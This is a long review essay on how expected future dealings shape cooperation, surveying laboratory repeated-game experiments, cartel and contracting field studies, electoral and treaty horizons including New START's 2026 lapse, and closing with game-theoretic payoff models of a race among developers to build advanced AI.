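People may fail to cooperate because they doubt the other player, or because they haven't worked out what is best for them. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the doubt by having people play against a computer program. The players knew that it used grim trigger and could see on the screen what it would do in the coming round. The payoffs gave δ a critical value of 0.5, so the right policy was to cooperate throughout if δ was above that, and otherwise to defect throughout.

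A hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, with six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. First-round cooperation among the students rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7, a much steeper increase than Duffy and colleagues calculate for games between people. Removing doubt about the other player therefore made people more responsive to the length of the game. But at δ = 0.4, where defecting earns more, more than half of both groups cooperated.

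Other errors are harder to explain. About half of the participants cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the program was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Many also started by cooperating and then defected, as if they could guess which round would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing. Participants had no basis for such a guess, because the chance of another round never changed. In an earlier draft, Duffy and colleagues calculated that a student who knew every ending in advance could have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 from the best policy for someone who didn't.

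End-timing became more common as participants gained experience, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test seemed more inclined to do it. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the experiment in person in 2025, with values of δ up to 0.85, only 3 percent of the students played perfectly.

Players who believe that an open-ended game becomes more likely to end as it goes on expect fewer and fewer future rounds, which makes cooperation harder to sustain even if the true odds of ending are constant. In other experiments, researchers often attribute a mid-game defection against a cooperating partner to a mistake or a loss of trust, but the player may have been trying to defect before the partner did.

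### From students to firms and governments

In Dal Bó's experiment, a player facing a defector gained 12.5 cents by defecting too. The pooled experiments showed no significant effect of the scale of the payments, but all of them paid small sums, so they offer no direct evidence about someone whose company or country is at stake. Such a person may calculate more carefully than a student, and may also fear the sucker's payoff more than its size in money would suggest.

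The experiments also test only the effect of the continuation probability. Students who wait a few seconds between rounds don't have to weigh this year's profit against next year's, or this term of office against the next. If managers and ministers are impatient in ways that rolling a die can't reproduce, the laboratory results on δ may still apply to them, but that is an inference from the theory.

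Participants in the laboratory know the payoffs, the odds of another round and what their partner just did, while firms and governments have to estimate all three. Dal Bó reports that Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette found less cooperation as the signal of the other player's behaviour became noisier, as the theory predicts. In this respect, conditions outside the laboratory are less favourable to cooperation. But most of these experiments don't let people talk, sign agreements or choose their partners, and firms and governments can usually do all three.

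A bigger problem is that the large effects of δ appear after people have played the same game with many different partners. Construction firms that bid against each other every month may get that kind of practice, but two nuclear powers can't start again with a new partner. For them, the estimates for a first game may be the better guide, and in those the length of the game made only a small difference. Governments have advisers and months to think, which might substitute for practice, though the people who played against a fully explained program also had everything they needed to find the best policy.

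The negative results are easier to generalize beyond the laboratory than the positive ones. If students who know the payoffs and the odds of another round often fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium, there is little reason to assume that firms or governments with less information will cooperate just because it is an equilibrium.

Finally, boards and cabinets make decisions in groups. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) compared teams of two with individuals in games with a known ending. The teams cooperated less at first but soon cooperated at least as much as individuals. Their discussions showed that they often planned to defect just before the other side would, without considering that the other side might be planning the same.

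## Cartels and contracts: field evidence from firms

Economists test the theory on firms by finding situations in which the value of future dealings changed and checking whether cooperation changed too. They have studied cartels most closely because courts and regulators publish a good deal about how cartels worked.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

In the early 1880s, American railroads carrying grain from Chicago to the east coast set their rates together through the Joint Executive Committee. Congress did not outlaw price-fixing until 1890, so the railroads could do this openly. Their rates collapsed and recovered several times.

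A low rate in a given week could result from a price war, weak demand or low costs. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, separated these explanations using weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He estimated how demand and costs affected the rate, using a model that allowed the railroads to switch between colluding and competing. He then tested it against a model in which only demand and costs could change the rate. He rejected this second model, so at least some of the collapses came from changes in how the railroads behaved.

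Green and Porter's theory of price wars as punishment predicts such switches, but a cartel that fell apart and formed again would produce them too. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) compared that theory with a rival by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which cheating is most tempting during a boom because current sales are large compared with later ones. He found some support for Green and Porter's theory.

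The railroads could also foresee a drop in business each spring, when the ice on the Great Lakes melted and ships competed for the grain. In *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh modelled a cartel that expects a large and lasting drop in demand, and showed that it can't sustain the full monopoly price right up to the drop.

Suppose four equal railroads each earn 1 a round, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. A railroad that undercuts the others gains their combined profit of 3 once but loses later profits worth 0.8/0.2 = 4, so all four stick to the agreement. If everyone knows that demand will halve permanently next round, those later profits are worth only 2, and undercutting is more profitable. The cartel can survive by lowering its price until each member earns two thirds of the usual profit, because undercutting then gains only 2. The expected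 fall in profits also makes cooperation less valuable in earlier rounds, so the cartel has to start lowering its price seven rounds before demand falls.

The railroads behaved similarly. Lobato and Walsh found that, while the lakes were closed, the number of weeks left until they opened helped to explain the cartel's downward revisions of its rate. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads also mattered. This is some of the most direct field evidence that firms cooperate less when they foresee a loss of future profit, even before the loss occurs, although it comes from a handful of winters.

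Debt may also have led the railroads to put less weight on future profits. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with the express companies, which had a cartel in the same period. The railroads were heavily in debt and their agreement broke down repeatedly, while the express companies were all creditors and their agreement never broke down. Because the comparison covers only two cartels, some other difference between the industries could explain the result.

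### How long cartels last

A larger sample gives a better test of whether impatience ends cartels. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range from about one year to 29. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how a cartel's features changed its chance of ending each year, and they distinguished cartels that the authorities broke up from those whose members gave up.

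Levenstein and Suslow could classify how 79 cartels ended. The authorities broke up 49 of them. The other 30 ended because members cheated, producers outside the cartel grew too large, or a member confessed in return for amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow count these confessions as the members' own decisions because a firm weighs the cartel's future profits before it confesses. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, for instance, told the European Commission about its cartel in methionine, a feed additive, but not about its cartel in methylglucamine. Monsanto, a large outside producer, had already made the methionine cartel nearly useless, while the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

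The table shows how many times more likely a cartel with each feature was to end in a given year:

| | Members gave up | Authorities broke it up |
|---|---|---|
| A member could not cover its interest payments | 3.4 | not estimated |
| The cartel punished cheats | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| The cartel had a scheme to compensate members | 0.14 | not estimated |
| A trade association helped to run it | 0.2 | 2.5 |

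The top row fits the theory best, because a firm's likely bankruptcy lowers δ for both the firm and its partners. The partners may even prefer to cut prices to hasten its exit. In principle, they could keep it cooperating by giving it a larger share of the market, as a patient firm can with an impatient one, but the figure of 3.4 suggests that cartels often failed to do so. The estimate is uncertain, however, because members were likely to go bankrupt in only about 20 of the 499 cartel-years with financial data.

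Market interest rates had no detectable effect. This is not very surprising, because they change the discount factor δ very little. Even at an annual rate of 14 percent, the highest in the data, δ is about 0.88 a year. Seven equal firms, roughly the average membership, need only 0.86 to collude if they take a year to detect undercutting, and less if they detect it sooner. An ordinary rise in interest rates would therefore end only a cartel whose δ was already close to the minimum it needed.

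But in a later study of American cartels, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, were high. They gathered data on 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and could analyse 247 of them in detail. The longer period includes larger economic swings, which may make an effect easier to find. However, the records do not show why each cartel ended, so the study can't distinguish cartels that members abandoned from those that prosecutors ended. Every cartel also faces the same national interest rate in a given year, so the rate's effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

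Only 19 percent of the 81 international cartels carried out a punishment, and the members of those cartels were four times as likely to give up. This fits poorly with the theory that price wars hold a cartel together. But cartels with more cheating will punish more, so the link does not show that punishing was a mistake. Levenstein and Suslow also found that punishments often reflected a deeper quarrel about how to divide the market. Most cartels tolerated a little cheating.

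A third of the cartels had a way to correct deviations without a price war. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those that had sold less. This took away much of the gain from overselling, and members did not have to decide whether a producer had cheated or just been lucky with customers. Cartels with such schemes were about one seventh as likely to collapse from within as those without, perhaps partly because only members who already trusted each other would agree to them.

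The number of members had no clear effect, although in theory larger cartels are harder to sustain. This may be because the sample includes only cartels that formed, so a group of 20 firms appears in it only if something else, often a trade association, made collusion workable.

### What prosecutors find

These studies include only cartels that the authorities caught. Some cartels collapse within weeks and never attract attention, and leaving them out makes the average life look too long. Others may never be caught, and if those are the best run, leaving them out makes the average look too short. Start dates are also uncertain, since prosecutors record only the period for which they have evidence.

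Enforcement affects which cartels appear in the data. In a model by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, more aggressive enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse at once, leaving the more durable ones to be discovered. Consistent with this, cartels caught after 1998 had lasted longer than those caught between 1995 and 1998. The average life of eight years therefore describes convicted cartels, and we can infer little from it about how often firms that try to collude succeed. This problem affects the comparison between distressed and healthy cartels less, though that comparison still omits any cartel that collapsed from distress before the authorities noticed it.

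### Why the vitamin C cartel collapsed first

Igami and Sugaya (2022), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated how much the members of four vitamin cartels of the 1990s stood to gain by staying in them, using data and testimony from American courts and European agencies. The vitamin C cartel broke up in 1995, while the cartels for vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene lasted until their prosecution in 1999.

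Igami and Sugaya built a repeated-game model of each vitamin market and calculated the value of continuing to collude minus the value of cheating. For vitamin C, the difference was probably negative by the time the cartel collapsed. For the other cartels, it was clearly positive until the authorities stepped in.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, the vitamin C cartel faced new producers outside the agreement just as demand fell. Either problem alone might not have ended it. "When the future doesn't look so good, it's hard for collusion to survive," Sugaya says there. The other three cartels had neither problem. The vitamin B6 cartel, which Igami and Sugaya did not study, followed a similar course. Levenstein and Suslow report that Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and that the cartel gave up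 in 1994.

The vitamin C makers lost future profit to entrants, and the railroads lost it to a change of season. Neither group had to become less patient for cooperation to weaken. The evidence is weaker than an experiment because the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what firms would have earned by cheating, and there are only four cartels. The test is still unusually sharp because the firms sold similar products in the same decade, some belonged to more than one of the cartels, and the theory correctly distinguished the cartel that failed from those that did not.

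### Highway builders and their subcontractors

Expected future profit kept vitamin makers overcharging their customers, and it can also let firms trust each other with work that no contract fully describes. A builder cannot write down everything a subcontractor should do if the ground is softer than expected. But a subcontractor who wants more work from that builder has a reason to solve the problem quickly instead of holding out for extra money.

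Firms with a long history may work well together for reasons other than expected future dealings. They may have a long history because they work well together, or they may have learned each other's habits, which helps even if they never expect to meet again. Gil and Marion (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting*, avoided both problems by studying highway contracts that California awards by sealed bid. The number of contracts coming up in an area depends on its roads, not on how well any two firms get on.

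The 2009 version of Gil and Marion's paper covers 5,120 contracts from May 1996 to October 2005, with about 26,000 bids from 1,735 firms. Each bidder had to name its main subcontractors, so Gil and Marion could count how often the bidder had worked with them. They then compared bids in districts and periods with many upcoming contracts with bids in those with few, controlling for job size, the number of bidders and lasting differences between firms.

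Past dealings with subcontractors lowered firms' bids, but only where more contracts were due. The estimates imply that with about 45 contracts due in the district over the next year, close to the average, a firm with ten past dealings with its subcontractors would bid roughly 3 percent less than a firm with none. With no contracts due, the gap would be about 1 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Contracts one to two years away made no difference, perhaps because firms knew little about them.

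The 20 largest firms were also more likely to bid where they had worked with local subcontractors before, and this effect grew with the amount of upcoming work. Builders who relied heavily on one subcontractor bid somewhat less, but future work did not strengthen this effect. This result fits less well with the idea that the threat of losing future work keeps subcontractors honest, because that threat should matter more for these builders.

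The effects are small, and a lower bid is only indirect evidence of cooperation, since nobody observed whether subcontractors worked harder. Gil and Marion had data only on state contracts, but local governments spent nearly as much on highways, so firms in a district with few state contracts may still have expected to meet again. Even so, this is the closest that field evidence on firms comes to varying expected future dealings independently of who the partners are. Researchers can rarely randomize how long firms expect to deal with each other, and firms that expect to do so for years usually differ in other ways from those that don't.

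A policy that lengthens firms' horizons will help harmful agreements as well as useful ones. A highway agency that announces a steady programme of work gives builders and subcontractors a reason to treat each other well, but it also discourages builders who rig their bids from undercutting one another.

### Kenyan roses

Kenyan rose exporters can sell to regular foreign buyers or on a spot market, where the price changes constantly. Courts won't readily enforce a promise to deliver, so an exporter that delivers to a regular buyer when the spot price is higher gives up money to preserve the relationship. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2010), in *The Value of Relationships*, used this to put a minimum value on each relationship. Suppose an exporter owes a buyer 10,000 roses and could get 5 cents more per rose on the spot market. If it delivers anyway, the relationship must be worth at least $500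 to it.

In *The value of relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) found that the value of a relationship between an exporter and a buyer limits how much they trade and rises with the relationship's age. They also studied an outbreak of ethnic violence that suddenly left exporters unable to supply all their buyers, so that exporters had to choose whom to serve. Macchiavello and Morjaria report that deliveries were highest for relationships of middling age and lower for both new and old ones. If the value of the relationship were all that mattered, the buyers with the longest relationships should have done best.

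The proposed explanation is reputation. A new relationship is worth little, so the exporter has little reason to make sacrifices for it. In an old relationship, the buyer already knows that the exporter is reliable and will not take a missed delivery during a crisis as a sign of bad faith. Exporters in relationships of intermediate age have something valuable to lose and still have to prove themselves.

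This complicates the idea that expecting more future dealings increases cooperation in every round. Partners who trust each other can tolerate being let down when there is a good excuse, much as most cartels tolerated a little cheating. Although the violence was unexpected, the ages of the relationships were not random, and exporters may have kept their oldest customers for reasons that also affected deliveries.

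### Managers with shorter horizons than their firms

The managers who run a firm may leave or sell their shares long before the firm stops operating. The evidence on how this affects their decisions concerns investment more than cooperation between firms. Like cooperation, research spending lowers profit now and raises it later.

Many managers say they would sacrifice later profit to meet an earnings target. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if this cost the firm some value. The questions were hypothetical, but executives have little reason to exaggerate such behaviour.

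Share awards offer a way to measure managers' time horizons. Managers often cannot sell these shares until a vesting date several years later, and as that date approaches they have more reason to care about the current share price. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, compares chief executives who had more and less equity about to vest. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so current investment opportunities are unlikely to explain them. In an early version of the paper, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of vesting equity was associated with a fall in research growth of 0.11 percent of the firm's assets, or about 37 percent of the average.

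Evidence on departing executives is more mixed. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that chief executives spent less on research in their last years in office, though the reductions were smaller for those who owned many shares. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993) argued in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover* that poor performance explains most such changes, since struggling firms cut spending and replace their chief executives.

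A manager with a short horizon may still keep an agreement with another firm. If investors know about the agreement and expect cheating to end it, the share price will fall as soon as the manager cheats, so even a manager about to sell shares has a reason to cooperate. Investors may well know about a joint venture or a major supply contract, but they are much less likely to know about a secret cartel. A manager who breaks a cartel may therefore be able to report higher profits and sell shares before investors learn that later profits will be lower.

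## Elections, term limits and expiring treaties: field evidence from governments

Legislators often know the date of their next election, some presidents can't stand again, and many treaties name their end date. Researchers have used such dates to test whether politicians with longer horizons cooperate more with other countries. The results are harder to interpret than those on cartels, partly because expecting a long future affects how governments make agreements as well as whether they keep them.

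### The case for long horizons

In 1985 Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane set out the optimistic view in the journal *World Politics*. States have no government above them to enforce their agreements, so each has to rely on the threat to respond in kind. Axelrod and Keohane argued that this threat works better when governments look far ahead, when the stakes stay about the same from one round to the next, and when each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. They thought economic relations met these conditions more often than military ones, in which a successful surprise attack could end the game.

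On this view, international organisations are useful even though they can't punish anyone, because regular meetings make later rounds more certain and shared data make violations easier to see. The view also predicts that cooperation will weaken when a government expects to lose office soon or a treaty is about to lapse.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted that a longer future makes agreements easier to enforce. But he pointed out that governments must first agree on which agreement to enforce, and that a longer future gives them more reason to hold out for the one they prefer.

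In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. A state gets 1 a year from its preferred deal and 0 from the other, and loses a fixed amount each year until they agree. In his numerical example the loss is 5, so compared with having no deal, a state gains 6 a year from its preferred deal and 5 from the other. The first state to give in gets the deal it likes less. The two states then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either can cheat on the agreement.

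Suppose both states discount the future at 10 percent a year. Winning the argument is worth an extra 1 a year forever, or 1/0.1 = 10 today. Holding out costs 5 a year. A state is indifferent between giving in and waiting if the other gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year, because the expected gain from waiting, 0.5 × 10 = 5 a year, then equals the cost. If both give in at that rate, agreement takes one year on average and has a 63 percent chance of happening within the first year.

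With more patient states, the prize is worth more and the yearly cost of waiting is the same, so the stalemate lasts longer. The table applies Fearon's formulas to other discount rates. The last column gives the longest time that cheating could stay hidden before the state with the worse deal would be tempted to cheat, if hidden cheating earns it 2 a year:

| Discount rate per year | Value of winning the argument | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year | Longest tolerable detection lag |
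|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 weeks | 99% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% | 12.5 years |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% | 25 years |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% | 63 years |

The patient states in the bottom row could enforce almost any agreement, but they take five years to reach one. The delay uses up the whole prize. Because giving in is always as good as waiting, neither state does better on average than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day.

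This is the least efficient equilibrium of the model. In others, one side is likely to give in at once. The model also rules out compromise, and bargaining theory usually predicts immediate agreement when both sides can compromise and know each other's losses from a stalemate. Fearon's answer is that governments don't know each other's losses, and a government that loses little from a stalemate may have to prove it by holding out. In a second version of the model, each state's yearly loss is somewhere between 1 and 2 and only that state knows it. At a 10 percent discount rate, a state that loses 1.5 a year holds out for up to four years and one that loses 1.1 for up to 17. At 5 percent, both periods double. Fearon concedes that the theory makes no clear prediction when the states can choose from many possible compromises, so his result shows only that a long future can delay agreement.

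### What negotiators argue about

Diplomats seem to spend far more effort negotiating terms than addressing the danger of cheating. For example, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little evidence that fear of reneging hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But Fearon points out that governments don't negotiate seriously when they expect an agreement to be unenforceable, so a sample of real negotiations leaves out the cases in which cheating was the main obstacle.

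He therefore looked at nuclear arms control over two decades instead of at single treaties. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the American side was more interested in winning over public opinion than in a deal. Serious bargaining started in the early 1960s with a ban on atmospheric tests, which each side could detect on its own. Once satellites could count missile launchers, the two governments could bargain over those too, and they argued mainly over how many each could have.

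Poor monitoring explains part of the delay. Fearon thinks a bargaining problem explains more, and his best evidence is a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. This is close to the reasoning in the model, since Dulles expected the other side to concede first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the wait. One memo doesn't establish why a government acted as it did for a decade, and Fearon calls his assessment preliminary.

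Trade talks show more clearly how a deadline works. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before President Johnson's authority to negotiate ran out. His administration had not asked Congress to extend it, which convinced the other governments that no better offer was coming. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Congress had already provided for an extension of up to two years, so the first deadline put little pressure on them.

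Fearon's model also implies that states should settle faster when the gains from a deal will last only a short time. In a related argument, Bearce (2002) holds that members of a fragile institution have a stronger incentive to settle if they value it and a stalemate might destroy it. A shorter or less certain future might therefore help governments reach agreements but make those agreements harder to keep.

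A short expected future may also reduce the number of negotiations. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, added a phase before Fearon's bargaining and enforcement phases, in which states decide whether to bargain. If a longer future makes agreements enforceable, it should lead more governments to negotiate, even if their talks last longer. Anyone who measures only how long talks last will then miss the cases in which a short future prevented them. Whether bargaining or enforcement is the greater problem also varies by subject. With multilateral economic sanctions, the main problem seems to be that traders and governments defect after the coalition has agreed.

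### Impatient members of OPEC

Blaydes (2004), in *Rewarding Impatience*, showed that the less patient side can get the better terms when the parties also have to enforce what they agree. An impatient state, like an impatient cartel member, will break a deal that gives it too little. In most bargaining models, the more patient side gets the better terms because it can wait longer.

Fearon illustrates this with an example in which cheating stays hidden for five years and again earns 2 a year. A state with a discount rate between 25 and 39 percent would keep the deal it prefers but break the other one. If a more patient partner held out for its own preferred deal, the state would agree to it and then break it, so the partner does best to concede at once.

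Blaydes tested the idea on the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose members agree on how much oil each may produce. She found that, beyond a threshold, members that discounted the future more heavily tended to get better production offers. In *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'* (2006), Goodrich reported computer-related errors in her analysis, corrected them, and added controls for lasting differences between countries. These controls matter because a member with a large population and small reserves may differ from Saudi Arabia in many ways besides its patience. Blaydes replied in *'Rewarding Impatience' Revisited* (2006).

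The theory is sound, but the evidence from OPEC supports it only weakly. Members have exceeded their quotas so routinely that some political scientists doubt whether OPEC restrains production at all. If it doesn't, a generous quota is worth little, and the threat of cheating isn't needed to explain it.

### Politicians who face re-election

A treaty binds countries, which last indefinitely, but the people who decide whether to honour it hold office for a few years. In *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet modelled two permanent countries in a prisoner's dilemma, each run by a policymaker who serves a limited term but may be re-elected. A policymaker who can't be re-elected is playing the last round. In an earlier version of the paper, Sahuguet and Conconi found that the most efficient cooperation is possible only if policymakers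 can be re-elected.

Conconi and Sahuguet found that cooperation can be easier between politicians who face elections than between rulers who stay forever, because elected leaders can lose office for breaking an agreement, as in McGillivray and Smith's model. But they also show that elections can distort cooperation. If voters give too much weight to recent events, leaders in two countries may collude to get each other re-elected. Each might, for example, time concessions to suit the other's campaign.

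These results depend on voters rewarding cooperation. American trade policy is a test of what politicians do when many voters may not. In *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms*, Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014) studied congressional votes on all major bills to liberalise trade since the early 1970s. Members of the House of Representatives serve two years and senators six, and a third of the Senate comes up for election every two years. So on any bill, some legislators are within two years of an election while others have at least four years left.

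Senators supported freer trade more often than representatives did. This could reflect something other than term length, since a senator represents a whole state and a representative only a district. But senators in the last two years of their terms, who were as close to an election as House members, were no more supportive than House members and less supportive than senators with more time left.

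The last comparison is the most informative because it held both between senators voting on the same bill and for the same senator voting on different bills at different points in a term. A senator's party, home state and convictions change little over six years, so they can't easily explain why the same person became more protectionist as an election came closer.

Conconi and colleagues found that a coming election turned senators against trade, but not if they were retiring or held safe seats. Retiring senators have the shortest future in the job, so a short horizon alone does not seem to explain the effect. A plausible reason that senators worried about keeping their seats turned against trade is that imports hurt particular industries soon and visibly, whereas the benefits of lower prices are spread thinly over all consumers.

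In the model, fear of losing office thus keeps a leader loyal to an agreement that voters value, while in the Senate it makes a politician abandon a policy that some voters resent. These findings are compatible because both depend on what voters will punish. The decisions also differ, since a senator who votes against a trade bill is refusing to open markets further rather than breaking an existing agreement, and one vote among a hundred rarely decides the outcome.

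Studies of leaders in their last term are closer to the theory. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) combines data on term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 with records of conflicts between states. Democracies rarely fight each other, but those whose leaders couldn't stand again were as prone to conflict as autocracies. In countries with a two-term limit, conflicts were more likely in the leader's last term. This supports the view that the prospect of an election restrains leaders. But second-term presidents also have more experience and have already won twice, so the ban on a third term isn't the only difference between them and first-term presidents.

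### Unstable governments

Instability, like fixed election dates, can shorten a government's horizon. A coalition that might fall next month may discount the future as heavily as a firm close to bankruptcy. Beth Simmons used government instability to measure short horizons in her 1994 study of monetary cooperation between the world wars. Fearon considers the measure a success, though Simmons warned that it probably explained only a small part of the differences between countries. Stable governments varied a great deal in how willing they were to cooperate.

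Political instability can also make governments keener to sign treaties. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler model politicians who want sustainable environmental policy in the future but are tempted to raise consumption while they hold office. A politician who may soon lose power can use a treaty to bind a rival party. In the model, more countries sign than would if politicians' preferences were consistent over time, especially when politics is unstable and polarised and pollution does little harm across borders.

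This can be consistent with the usual view that unstable governments make poor partners, because signing and complying are separate decisions. A government can sign an agreement because it expects to leave office, and its successor may then dislike the terms. Studies that count only signatures could therefore find that short horizons help cooperation even if they reduce compliance.

### Testing policymakers directly

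In all of the evidence above, researchers infer patience from a person's position, but they can also measure it directly. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, used experiments to measure patience and skill at strategic reasoning, meaning the ability to foresee how others will respond over several steps of a game, in 509 university students and 92 people with experience in American policymaking. They then asked the same people which trade agreements they would prefer and whether they would ratify them.

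Participants who were more patient or better at strategic reasoning were more likely to prefer treaties with many members, which promised larger long-run benefits. Adding an enforcement mechanism made people more willing to ratify an agreement, but strategic skill had about twice the effect. Policymakers and students showed similar patterns, which makes it somewhat more reasonable to apply laboratory results to officials.

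The experiment supports the view that patience favours cooperation, at least when someone else has already written the treaty. It can't test Fearon's argument, because the participants were not holding out against an opponent for better terms. Its measure of patience is also weak evidence of how the same official would behave when facing an election, since a patient person in an insecure job may still act on a short horizon.

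In laboratory games about dividing a resource, a higher chance of further rounds leads to more wasteful outcomes when one side's bargaining strength is going to change. The side that expects to lose strength can't trust the other to honour today's division later, so patience doesn't solve the problem.

### New START and its last day

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had an end date that both sides knew years ahead. The two presidents signed it in 2010, and it came into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. In 2021 the two governments used the only extension it allowed, which moved the end date to 5 February 2026.

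Backward induction implies that New START should have unravelled once its end date was fixed. Part of the treaty did collapse early, but for other reasons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The limits lasted longer than the inspections, even though the treaty was nearing its end.

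One reason may be that the treaty's expiry was not a last round in the theory's sense. The two countries hold about 87 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, and they expected to keep deterring each other after the treaty ended in February. A side that put extra warheads on its missiles in January would have gained little before the other could respond.

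In September 2025, during the treaty's last year, Vladimir Putin offered to observe its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but Moscow says it never received a reply. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. The treaty lapsed without a replacement.

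Accounts of what followed differ. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. A source had told the newspaper in August that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. If the handshake deal existed, it would have run out in August, and there is no sign that it led to an outline of a new treaty.

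Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, accused Washington of letting New START lapse so that it could expand its arsenal quickly. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency and not a neutral source, but the accusation is partly consistent with the American position. The Trump administration did not want to limit its own weapons while China was building up.

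This fits Fearon's bargaining problem better than it fits unravelling. Russia wanted to keep the old terms for a while, and the United States preferred to go without limits in the hope of better ones. As in the Uruguay Round, a deadline did not force a concession. Alternatively, China's growing arsenal may have changed what the limits were worth to Washington, so that no deal with Russia alone would have been worth signing. In that case the two countries were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and patience had little to do with the outcome. A refusal to sign is consistent with both explanations, so this case alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

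Adding countries makes the bargaining harder. American officials insist on including China, and the Kremlin says that talks can't ignore the British and French arsenals. Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Any new limit will also need a way to count warheads. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, which is what the inspections were for. Without inspections, a build-up could stay hidden for longer, and in the theory this means governments must be more patient for restraint to last.

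On 19 October 2026 Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear weapons with Putin and Xi Jinping. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman called for talks to resume soon, but warned that they would be long and complicated. The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, a Sputnik article (Blinova, 2026), reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

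## Mathematical models of a race to build advanced AI

Several companies and governments are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best human experts in every kind of mental work. Some also want to build superintelligence, which would far exceed those experts. Many of the people involved warn that such systems could escape human control. A developer can race, building as fast as possible, or pace itself, holding development to the rate at which safety work advances. Researchers have modelled when rivals would pace themselves voluntarily, and much of their disagreement is about which game the rivals are playing.

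### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The usual case for racing is that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A state would then most like to be the only one racing and most fear being the only one holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from payoffs that express this view and revise them in three steps. The table gives one state's payoffs, with the temptation gain g and sucker's loss ℓ that follow from them:

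| | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the other races | Both race | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A race makes catastrophe likelier | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A decisive lead is hard to get | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agreements and deterrence make restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
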